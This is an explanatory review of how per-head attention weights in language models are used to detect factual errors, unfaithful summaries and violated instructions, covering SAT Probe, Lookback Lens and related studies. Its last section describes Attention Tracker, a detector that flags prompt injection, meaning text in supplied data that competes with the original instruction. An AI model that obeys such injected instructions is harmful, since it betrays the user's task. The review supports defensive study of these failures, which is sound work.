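# Per-head attention features as detectors of violated constraints and unfaithful text

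## Attention heads, the features built on them, and how a detector is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it combines information from all the text before it, including the user's question, any document the user supplied, and the answer so far. Most language models in use are transformers, in which attention heads move this information between tokens. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. For each new token, every head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read these shares.

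Language models produce wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, so several groups have built detectors that use the attention shares to predict whether an answer is wrong, or unfaithful to its source. For example, if a user asks for a film by a particular director and almost no head attends to the director's name while the model answers, the answer is suspect. Because a thousand heads give different readings, the designer of a detector has to choose whether to keep them all, keep a few, or average them into one number. The published results on that choice are harder to compare than they look.

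### How a head computes its weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Each token enters a layer of the model as a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To settle how much token j should count for the current token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) and divides by the square root of d, the length of those lists:

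score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, i))]

The sum stops at i because a model that generates text from left to right masks all later tokens. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 on three tokens become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so a head can raise its weight on one token only by lowering its weight on others. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that long vectors give large dot products, which push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish.

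They also gave each layer eight heads, each with its own three matrices, because several heads can attend to different places for different kinds of information, whereas a single head has to average over them. Later models have more layers and more heads per layer. A model with L layers of H heads has L × H heads, so Llama-2 7B, the smallest of a family of models Meta released in 2023, has 32 × 32 = 1,024. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, used the whole family, including the 13B model, with 40 × 40 = 1,600 heads, and the 70B model, with 80 × 64 = 5,120. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, count 16,128 in Llama 3.1 405B.

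### Weight and contribution

After computing the attention weights, a head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an output matrix into the model's running representation of the current token. The *attention contribution* of token j is its weighted value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. The contribution is a vector with a length and a direction, while the weight is a single number between 0 and 1.

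A large attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2.0 to the sum, twice the length that a weight of 1.0 adds when the value vector has length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this effect in BERT, an older transformer with 144 heads. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors they multiply there are short, which largely offsets the large weights. Across separator tokens, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

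Direction matters as well, since vectors that point opposite ways cancel. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) split each token's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B into its attention weight, its relative length and its alignment with the layer's output. For tokens after the first, weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution. Adding length raised this to 58%, while adding alignment instead raised it to 83%. They also tested four measures of a token's importance by blanking out the value vectors of the tokens each measure ranked highest. Raw attention weight was the worst of the four at identifying the tokens the model depended on.

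The first token of the prompt is the extreme case. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found almost 80% of all attention on it, though it usually carries no meaning. They explain this as a way for a head to have almost no effect when it isn't needed, because the first token's value vector is short and so yields a small output even when heavily weighted. Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute that the token has so little effect, because the model's predictions got worse as they shrank that vector towards zero. Even in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, about 46% of heads give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. Those heads have an average of at most 0.2 left for the director's name and everything else, so a detector feature that counts the first token as part of the context will have very different values from one that leaves it out.

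These objections apply much more to reading an attention weight as a measure of influence than to using it to predict errors. A detector needs a number that differs between right and wrong answers, and a weight can differ without causing anything. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried weights and contributions in the same detector and reported that weights did better, though not on every dataset.

### Two failures to detect

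A *factual error* is an answer that fails at least one constraint of a question asked without a supporting document. The model must answer such a question from what it stored in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the question as a set of constraints, each with a verifier that returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For example, a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the publication date. A Hemingway novel from 1952 meets only the first, so it is a factual error. The *constraint tokens* are the tokens that name a constraint, here the author's name and the dates.

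A *contextual hallucination* is generated text that the supplied context does not support. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for cases where the prompt contains the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. In one example from the paper, Llama-2-7B-Chat summarised a news article and included a sum of $100m that the article does not mention. In this example, the article's tokens are the *context tokens*.

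A contextual hallucination is judged against the document, so a claim the document does not support counts even if it is true, while faithfully copying the document's own mistake does not. Low attention to the document is a fairly direct warning of this failure, because the needed fact was there to copy. For a factual error, the needed fact is not in the prompt. A head can attend strongly to Hemingway's name even if the model never learned when his books came out, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues saw failures despite attention to the constraint. Attention therefore means something different for each failure, and there is no good reason to assume that a detector built for one will catch the other.

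### From weights to a prediction

A head gives a weight to every earlier token, so the designer first has to reduce these weights to one number per head, a *per-head feature*. SAT Probe, the detector of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, takes the head's largest weight on any constraint token. Lookback Lens compares the head's mean attention to the context with its mean attention to the answer so far. Both methods keep a separate feature for each head, which gives 1,024 features per answer or passage for Llama-2 7B.

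The usual classifier on top is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a coefficient w, adds everything up with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(answer is correct) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training picks the coefficients that make the labels of a set of example answers most probable. With the other heads held fixed, more attention from a head raises the predicted chance of a correct answer if its coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. Researchers call a small classifier like this, trained on a model's internal quantities, a *probe*.

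With 1,024 coefficients and perhaps one or two thousand labelled examples, plain logistic regression would fit chance patterns in the training set. Penalizing large coefficients reduces this overfitting. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Its pull toward zero weakens as a coefficient shrinks, so coefficients rarely reach exactly zero. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values, and its pull stays constant. If a head's feature improves the fit too little to outweigh that pull, the feature's coefficient becomes exactly zero and the classifier ignores the head.

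An L1 penalty selects heads as a by-product of training because it sets some heads' weights to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a fairly strong L1 penalty after rescaling every feature to the same spread. Chuang and colleagues used their software's default L2 penalty. When two heads carry nearly the same information, L1 tends to keep one and drop the other, so a zero weight does not show that a head was uninformative.

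### Scoring a detector

A probe outputs a score, and using it to raise alarms requires choosing a threshold. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on that choice. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, 100 wrong answers and 300 right ones make 30,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If the detector is meant to flag wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.8 means that it scores the wrong answer higher in 24,000 of those pairs. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, while a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage, so 85.3 means 0.853.

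AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors on one dataset, but it can make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 may be useful when half the answers are wrong, but when only one answer in a hundred is wrong, most of its alarms will be false with the same AUROC.

### All heads, some heads, or the average

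A detector can use the heads in three ways. It can keep every head as a separate feature, which for Llama-2 7B means 1,024 inputs and 1,024 coefficients. It can use *head selection*, keeping only some heads, chosen by labels, by a rule, or from earlier research on what the heads do. Or it can use *head-averaged attention*, which replaces the separate values for all heads in a layer, or in the whole model, with their mean.

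This allows two comparisons that papers often combine. One compares selected heads with all heads, to test whether, say, 10 separate features predict errors as well as 1,024. The other compares separate features with their average, to test whether giving each head its own coefficient helps. A detector can also select ten heads and then average them. If ten selected heads with ten coefficients beat the average over the whole model, the result doesn't show whether the selection or the separate coefficients helped.

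Two invented examples show how much the answers can differ. In the first, a model has two heads. Head A gives the context a weight of 0.6 in faithful text and 0.3 in unfaithful text. Head B gives it 0.2 in faithful text and 0.5 in unfaithful text. The average is 0.4 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A classifier with separate features can use A minus B, which is 0.4 for faithful text and −0.2 for unfaithful text. Either head alone would also work. Something like this may happen in real models. Chuang and colleagues found heads with positive and negative coefficients, and a detector restricted to either sign did worse than one that could use both.

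The second invented example favours the average. Sixteen heads each give a slightly higher reading in faithful text, by half a standard deviation (sd), with normally distributed noise. One such head has an AUROC of about 0.64. Averaging leaves the shift as it was and cancels some of the noise, and how much depends on ρ, the correlation between the noise of any two heads. For H heads:

separation = shift / (sd × sqrt((1 + (H − 1)ρ) / H))

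AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and the √2 enters because AUROC compares two random draws, each with its own noise. If the noise is independent across heads (ρ = 0), averaging sixteen heads cuts it to a quarter, which raises the separation from 0.5 to 2 and AUROC to 0.92. If the noise correlates at 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 73% and AUROC reaches only 0.69. Even a thousand heads would still give 0.69, because averaging does not remove the noise they share. Heads in one model process the same text, so assuming independent noise is optimistic.

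The same arithmetic covers the less convenient cases in the table below. All figures are invented or follow from the formula and its extension to unequal coefficients. A head is "informative" if its reading shifts at all.

| Sixteen heads | Average of all 16 | Average of the informative heads | Best separate coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shift by 0.5 sd, noise independent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
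| All shift by 0.5 sd, noise correlated at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One shifts by 2 sd, noise independent | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Eight shift by 0.5 sd, noise correlated at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

When every head shifts equally, separate coefficients gain nothing, because the best coefficients are all the same. When one head carries the whole signal, the fifteen idle heads obscure it, and selection recovers all of it. In the last row, eight heads carry no signal but share noise with the other eight, so a classifier can subtract them to cancel much of that noise. Selection discards the heads needed for this subtraction. Because of this subtraction, a head can get a negative coefficient without attending more to the context in unfaithful text, so the negative coefficients in Lookback Lens do not prove that the model contains heads like B.

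The right-hand column assumes unlimited labelled examples. A real classifier that fits 1,024 coefficients to a thousand labels will fall short of it by some unknown amount. A plain average has no coefficients to learn, so it can outperform separate features on a small dataset even where they would do better with more data.

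## SAT Probe: attention to constraint tokens in factual questions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who published SAT Probe in 2023, introduced the idea of predicting factual errors from attention to a question's constraints. All their results come from Llama-2 models. The 7B model gave the right birth year for only 18% of the basketball players tested, and the 70B model for 66%. Many of the errors may have occurred because the models lacked the relevant facts, so the results may carry over less well to models with more factual knowledge.

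Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023) had traced how a model arrives at a correct answer. They found evidence that the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, store facts about a subject. Attention heads then carry the relevant fact from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied what happens when the answer is wrong. On questions about players' birth years, they found large attention contributions from the player's name when the model was confident and right, and small ones when it failed. They note that invented answers could instead have come with more attention.

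### Questions as sets of constraints

The earlier studies described facts as triples such as (LeBron James, plays, basketball), which are equivalent to questions with one constraint. Framing questions in terms of constraints and verifiers also covers those with many right answers, such as a request for a Hemingway book from 1923 to 1939, and allows an answer to be partly right. It also gives some indication of how hard a question is, since the Llama-2 models did worse when fewer answers could satisfy the constraints.

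Someone still has to build the verifiers. For questions with one constraint, the verifier compares the first tokens of the answer with a reference answer, so it marks a correct answer as wrong if the wording is unexpected. For books and Nobel laureates, the researchers looked up the answer in Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it met the constraints, for example by checking whether the book's list of authors included the author in the question. A title missing from Wikidata fails both constraints.

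### One number per head

Each prompt stops just before the answer. It might ask for the year Michael Jordan was born in and then begin the reply with "The player was born in". SAT Probe reads the attention weights at the last token of this prompt, T, and keeps each head's largest weight on the tokens of the player's name, C:

feature(head) = max over tokens c in C of weight(T, c)

The probe can therefore make its prediction before the model has written any of the answer.

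SAT Probe takes each head's maximum attention over the parts of a name because of names like Kelly Oubre Jr. Meng and colleagues had found that the last token of a name usually matters most, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues mostly saw the same. In this name, however, "Oubre" got the most attention and "Jr." got very little. Suppose a head gives the three parts of the name weights of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.01 (invented numbers). Taking only the last part gives 0.01, averaging gives 0.06, and the maximum gives 0.15. Since each head has its own maximum, two heads can contribute values from different parts of the same name. The maximum loses some information, because a head with 0.15 on one part of the name gets the same value as a head with 0.15 on all three.

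The researchers supply the constraint tokens by hand, which is easy in a question built from a template because the name always fills the same slot. A question typed by a user has no marked slot, so a working detector would need another step to find the constraints. The experiments do not include that step, which would introduce its own errors.

### The classifier and the product rule

The classifier is the logistic regression with an L1 penalty described earlier. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the strength of the penalty with a constant, C = 0.05. In the usual software convention, training then minimizes

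|w₁| + |w₂| + … + C × (total loss over the training examples)

so a small C means a strong penalty. The penalty also has more force on small datasets, because the total loss grows with the number of examples, n. A head's coefficient stays at zero as long as the covariance between its feature and the classifier's remaining errors is below 1/(C × n). That threshold is 0.05 with 400 training examples and about 0.003 with 6,000. The probe therefore probably selects fewer heads on the smaller datasets. The paper doesn't report how many heads keep a non-zero coefficient, or how the same classifier does without the L1 penalty, so it provides no comparison of selected heads with all heads.

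For a question with several constraints, the probe scores each one and multiplies the scores. If it gives 0.9 for the author of a book and 0.4 for the publication date, the whole answer gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

This product is correct only if the two constraints succeed or fail independently. They often won't. For example, an invented book title fails both. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the true chance of meeting both constraints lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so the error is at most 0.06. Two probabilities of 0.6 also give 0.36, but the true chance can then lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The rule can therefore give equal scores to answers with quite different chances of being right, which can lower AUROC as well as distort the probabilities.

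### Results against the model's own confidence

The main baseline for SAT Probe is the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its answer. Confidence requires no training and no constraint tokens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared SAT Probe with confidence on 10 datasets with over 40,000 prompts in total, using Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. They repeated each test with 10 random splits into training and test data. For questions with two constraints, no pair of constraints appeared in both the training and test data of a split.

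The table gives AUROC for SAT Probe, then for confidence. The last three rows are the questions with two constraints.

| Question | Prompts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
| Film's director | 12,197 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
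| Song's performer | 2,813 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| Person's citizenship | 958 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.58 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 756 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Book by author and date | 1,492 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.76 |
| Nobel laureate by birthplace | 1,290 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
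| Word by first and last letter | 1,352 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.66 |

SAT Probe wins 12 of these 30 comparisons, loses 17 and ties one. All six of its wins on single-constraint questions come from mother tongue and citizenship. On citizenship, it wins partly because confidence predicts so poorly, with an AUROC of 0.51 for the 7B model, barely above chance. On questions about players, teams, films and songs, confidence wins every time, by 0.01 to 0.10.

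A gap of 0.10 matters in practice. The 7B model gets 42% of the film questions wrong. The error rate is 15% among the fifth of its answers that SAT Probe rates most reliable, and 4% among the fifth with the highest confidence. The authors describe SAT Probe as often comparable to confidence and marginally worse, which is fair for the table as a whole but understates the gap for films.

SAT Probe does better on questions with two constraints, where it wins six of nine comparisons, but these results rest on less data and some of the figures are inconsistent. The tables report that the 7B model met both constraints on 12% of the Nobel questions but met the birthplace constraint on only 6%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same answers. Even 12% of 1,290 prompts is only about 155 correct answers for both training and testing a classifier with 1,024 features. A difference like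 0.66 versus 0.65 is meaningless with so little data, though the 0.11 difference on word questions for the 70B model is much larger than the variation between random splits.

### Combining, stopping early and sharing one probe

Attention and confidence lead to different errors, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a classifier that uses both, with confidence added as one more feature. The combined predictor beats confidence alone in 20 of the 30 comparisons and does worse in two. On the 7B model's Nobel questions, it raises AUROC to 0.78, from 0.66 and 0.65 for the two signals separately. On the same model's film and song questions, adding attention to confidence doesn't help. Oddly, on the 70B model's citizenship questions, the combined predictor gets 0.70 while attention alone gets 0.78, even though the combined classifier has only one extra feature.

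SAT Probe can also identify which constraint failed, which confidence can't do because it is a single number for the whole answer. How well this works depends heavily on the constraint. On the 7B model's word questions, the probe gets an AUROC of 0.85 for the first letter and 0.62 for the last. Across all models and constraints, AUROC ranges from 0.60, for whether the 70B model's answer names a Nobel laureate, to 0.93, for the first letter on the 13B model.

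The probe can also save time. A model computes its layers in order, so a probe that uses only the first half of them can make its prediction when the computation is half done. The researchers trained probes on the attention weights up to a given layer and varied that layer. On most datasets, half the layers were enough for the 7B and 13B models, with little or no loss in AUROC. Probes on the 70B model lost some accuracy because its later layers added more useful information. A system that abandons likely wrong answers at the halfway point saves half the time it would have spent on them. It also loses some correct answers, and the number depends on the threshold.

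Each of these probes was specific to one kind of question. To test whether a single probe could work for all of them, Yuksekgonul and colleagues pooled the seven single-constraint datasets, trained a probe on half of the data and tested it on the other half. They describe the changes as "minor performance fluctuations", which is right for the 7B model, where AUROC falls by about 0.01 on average. The average drop is 0.03 for the 13B model and 0.06 for the 70B model. For the 70B model, AUROC falls on every dataset, including a drop from 0.79 to 0.69 on songs.

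A likely reason for the lower scores is that the best coefficients differ between kinds of question, at least in the larger models. If so, a head that signals an error about a song may be of little use for a birth year. The mixture might also lower scores on small datasets, such as songs, which make up only 7% of it. But this is a less likely reason, because basketball players make up a third and the 70B model's score on them still falls from 0.81 to 0.76. This is also an easy version of the test, because the training data contain every kind of question in the test data.

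### Weights against contributions

The appendix's claim that attention weights predict errors better than the lengths of attention contributions doesn't match its table for single-constraint questions. The lengths do better in 8 of the 21 comparisons, worse in 2, and the same in 11. The largest difference is on the 7B model's citizenship questions, with 0.76 for the lengths and 0.71 for the weights. The claim holds for questions with two constraints, where weights do better in 7 of 9 comparisons, by as much as 0.06.

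The choice therefore hardly seems to matter for prediction. Attention weights are easier to get, and these results are not a strong reason to compute anything else.

### Knowledge or fame

Llama-2 answers questions about famous people more accurately than questions about obscure ones. If heads attend more to famous names, a probe could predict errors well by measuring fame, without detecting anything about how the model handles the particular question.

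Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that attention weights are a good predictor of a basketball player's popularity. They measured the popularity of 4,022 players by the number of Wikimedia and other site links on each player's Wikidata page, then trained a linear model with an L1 penalty to predict it from the attention weights alone. On players held out from training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 for all three sizes of Llama-2.

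Attention also carries information that the popularity figures lack. On the four datasets with these figures, SAT Probe predicts errors better than popularity does for every model, by between 0.01 and 0.18. But the number of site links is only a rough substitute for how often a name appears in the training data, so attention may do better simply because it is a better measure of how familiar the name is to the model. A comparison between different sizes of Llama-2 supports this explanation. Where only the larger of two models answered correctly, it generally also attended more to the name, relative to its own maximum. The player is equally famous in both cases, so attention must partly depend on what each model knows. The paper does not include a test among equally familiar names, which would show whether attention predicts anything beyond familiarity.

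Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, offer a possible explanation for the low attention that SAT Probe detects. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into simpler components, and found components that indicate whether the model recognizes a person or film. Changing these components could make a model refuse to answer about a known entity or invent facts about an unknown one. The components also disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the final token. If this also happens in Llama-2, an unfamiliar name would cause the low attention. The probe would then detect questions about unfamiliar names well, but would be of little use when the model answers incorrectly about a familiar one.

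*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The paper illustrates the problem with Barack Obama. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may use that association, and so draw heavily on his name, both when it correctly says he studied there and when it wrongly says he was born there.

Their 12,293 questions ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the last token's attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed the error as driven by an association with the person if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as not tied to the person otherwise. They then trained a separate probe for each kind of error on the last token's attention weights to the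 name, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Errors to separate from correct answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to the person | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Driven by an association with the person | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The probe detects errors of ignorance very well but barely beats chance on errors of association. The 95% confidence interval for its score of 0.58 on Mistral starts at 0.50.

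Part of this contrast arises because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking the same attention that the probe reads, a problem they acknowledge for their own analysis of attention. An error counts as association-driven only if the model relied on the name more than it does for an average correct answer, so attention to the name can be expected to miss it. However, predictors that don't use attention show the same split. On Llama-3-8B, the person's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, has an AUROC of 0.87 for errors not tied to the person and 0.48 for association-driven ones. For the model's confidence, the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.49. A probe on the model's internal state at the last token is the best predictor of association-driven errors, but its AUROC is only 0.69.

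How much this matters depends on what people ask about. Association-driven errors make up 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors in the dataset, but about 29% for the most popular people and about 1% for the least popular. Users presumably ask about well-known people more often than a random Wikidata sample would suggest, so a detector's AUROC on such a sample probably overstates its performance in practice. It may also overstate performance on stronger models, which should make fewer errors from ignorance, leaving a larger share of the association-driven errors that attention misses. The association-driven errors in this retest plausibly explain some of the failures that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already seen despite attention to the constraint.

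### The average as a baseline

SAT Probe keeps every head as a separate input, but its results don't show that this is necessary. For the birth-year questions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also summed the attention contributions from the player's name over all heads and layers, grouped the questions by this total, and plotted the model's accuracy in each group. Accuracy rises with the total, so even this single number is informative. But they give no AUROC for it. A simple average might reach 0.60 on these questions, or 0.80, which would be nearly as good as the full probe's 0.81 on the 7B model.

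Several later studies have used pooled attention without comparing it with separate heads. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024), for example, sums contributions over layers and heads to study how models use retrieved documents. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the missing baseline because it uses pooled attention to detect errors. It averages the attention contributions from the constraint in layers 16 and 17 of LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. This average has an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.76 for confidence. The deficit is larger than any of SAT Probe's in the table above, but the task, the model and the choice of layers all differ, so pooling may not be the cause.

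*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) also averages attention over heads and uses constraint tokens marked by hand. In all six models it could measure, attention to the constraint was higher in runs with the correct answer than with an incorrect one. The maximum rank-biserial correlations, which measure how consistently one set of values exceeds another, ranged from 0.35 to 0.43. If the correct and incorrect runs are independent groups, AUROC equals (1 + r) / 2, which gives 0.68 to 0.72, but this conversion does not hold if the analysis pairs each correct run with an incorrect one. Even a valid conversion would not provide the baseline that SAT Probe lacks, because the study measures attention at the answer itself, while SAT Probe uses the last token before it.

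## Attention to written instructions: averaged measures and selected heads

Users often tell a model how to answer, for example in under 100 words, as valid JSON (a data format that programs can read), or without a certain word. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested extending SAT Probe to such constraints but tested only factual ones. The model's ignorance of facts probably explains much of SAT Probe's success, but a model needs no stored fact to obey "use no commas", so ignorance can't explain why it violates that instruction.

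Many of these constraints are also easy to check. IFEval, a common benchmark, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can verify. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, used it to show that 13 of 14 models followed instructions less well when the prompt asked them to reason step by step first. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. To find out why, they measured how much the models attend to the constraints.

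### Constraint attention, averaged over every head

GPT-4o first picks out the words that state each constraint, a step that SAT Probe left to the researchers. For each layer and each generated token t, Li and colleagues then compute

constraint attention(layer, t) = mean over constraint tokens j of [mean over heads of weight(t, j)]

Averaging this over all layers gives one number per generated token, which they plot as a curve along the response. Averaging it over the tokens of the final answer gives one number per layer. They compute that second number for two runs of the same prompt and subtract:

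drop(layer) = constraint attention without reasoning − constraint attention with reasoning

Constraint attention dropped in most cases. The average drop was larger where reasoning had worsened compliance than where it had improved it, especially in early and middle layers. The plots come from two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Li and colleagues conclude that lower constraint attention predicts these failures, but they compare only group averages. They report no AUROC, so the two groups could overlap almost completely.

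A positive drop means little by itself, because reasoning adds text between the instruction and the answer, and a head's weights must still sum to 1. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes that in long conversations, the prompt's share of a head's attention shrinks as 1/t if the head attends evenly to all t tokens. For example, suppose a head attends evenly and the prompt has 100 tokens. After 50 tokens of answer, each prompt token gets 1/150 of the attention. If 300 tokens of reasoning come before those 50, each prompt token gets 1/450. Constraint attention falls by two thirds, even though the head still gives the instruction's tokens the same weight as all the others.

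The contrast between the two groups is better evidence. Each case compares two answers to the same prompt, so differences in prompt difficulty alone can't explain the contrast. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance, which makes length an unlikely explanation.

Some of the labels are doubtful, however. In one example, the task was to write a haiku in Italian without commas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so, but its response was scored as a violation because its reasoning contained commas. More attention to the instruction during the answer could not have changed that label.

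Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether reasoning would help on a given prompt, with validation accuracy typically between 0.75 and 0.92. The classifiers were fine-tuned language models that did not use constraint attention, so the paper doesn't show whether the attention measure could also predict when reasoning helps.

### When the average misses the failure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, got a negative result for averaged attention on one kind of instruction. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. An answer failed if it contained the word. Rana measured attention at the start of the answer, averaged it over heads, and compared failures with successes among prompts where the model was about equally likely to produce the word without the instruction.

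The averages hardly differ between failures and successes. Where that likelihood was at least 80%, the forbidden word in the instruction got 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, while the words "Do not" got 0.006 in both. Across all prompts, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. A detector based on this comparison alone would have an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.485, slightly worse than chance.

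The outputs of the attention layers differ between successes and failures, even though the average weights don't. At layer 27, the last one, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a next-token probability) by 1.2 in successes and by only 0.8 in failures. The weights of individual heads might shift in opposite directions and cancel in the average, in which case per-head features could detect the failure. Or the value vectors might differ, which no classifier that reads only weights could detect. Rana didn't test individual heads, so the result is evidence against using the average but doesn't show that per-head features would do better.

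Even a perfect measurement of attention might miss most of the difference between failures and successes. The feed-forward part of the same layer raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 logits in failures and 9.7 in successes, a difference of 2.7 logits. The corresponding difference for attention was 0.4 logits.

A model can also attend to its instructions too much. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added five constraints that its solution already met. With the constraints added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 85.0% of its correct answers on questions that require several facts. The share of attention on the constraints was larger in failed attempts than in successful ones.

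This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because failure here means a wrong solution, not a broken instruction. But it does rule out using low attention to the instruction as a general sign of failure, because a single coefficient on average attention would have to be positive for one kind of failure and negative for the other.

### Selecting the heads that lose track of the instruction

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, built an actual detector, and it uses very few heads. It flags prompts in which the supplied data contains text that competes with the original instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. For each head, the feature is the total attention from the last token of the prompt, T, to the original instruction:

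feature(head) = sum over instruction tokens i of weight(T, i)

To select heads, Hung and colleagues ran the model on 30 generated sentences, and again on the same sentences with a competing instruction added. They kept a head if

(mean₁ − k × sd₁) − (mean₂ + k × sd₂) > 0

where 1 stands for the plain sentences, 2 for the altered ones, and k is 4 by default. If both standard deviations are equal, the means must lie more than eight of them apart. A head that passes therefore separates the 60 sentences almost perfectly. The *focus score* is the mean of the feature over the selected heads, and a low score raises the alarm.

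Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the focus score had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on one public benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, deepset. Asking the same models directly whether the text was safe gave 0.49 to 0.92 on deepset.

Hung and colleagues also made the comparison that SAT Probe lacks, varying k on Llama-3-8B to compute the same average over more or fewer heads. The head counts below are approximate, calculated from the reported percentages and the model's 1,024 heads.

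| Selection | Heads averaged | AUROC on deepset |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 0 | 855 | 0.824 |
| k = 1 | 438 | 0.825 |
| k = 2 | 106 | 0.906 |
| k = 3 | 21 | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 1 | 0.869 |

Three selected heads do far better than the average over all heads. Only the set of heads changes between the rows, so the improvement must come from selecting heads. With k = 0, the rule drops only the heads whose attention to the instruction did not decrease on the altered sentences. Removing these 169 heads hardly helps, so heads that move the wrong way are not the main problem. The far more numerous heads that respond weakly or erratically seem to mask the signal from the few good ones, as in the invented example where only one head carried the signal.

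The last row shows the risk of selecting heads on easy data. The one remaining head separated the generated sentences by roughly ten standard deviations or more, but it gets only 0.869 on deepset. Averaging three heads, or 21, evidently protects against relying on a head that works well mainly on the selection sentences.

Hung and colleagues tested this on one model and one dataset, and every row is still an average. They didn't train a classifier with a separate coefficient for each of the 1,024 heads, which might match or beat the three selected heads. Their labels also describe the prompt and not the answer. A prompt with competing text counts as positive even if the model follows its original instruction, so an AUROC of 0.99 is not evidence that the detector predicts violations that well.

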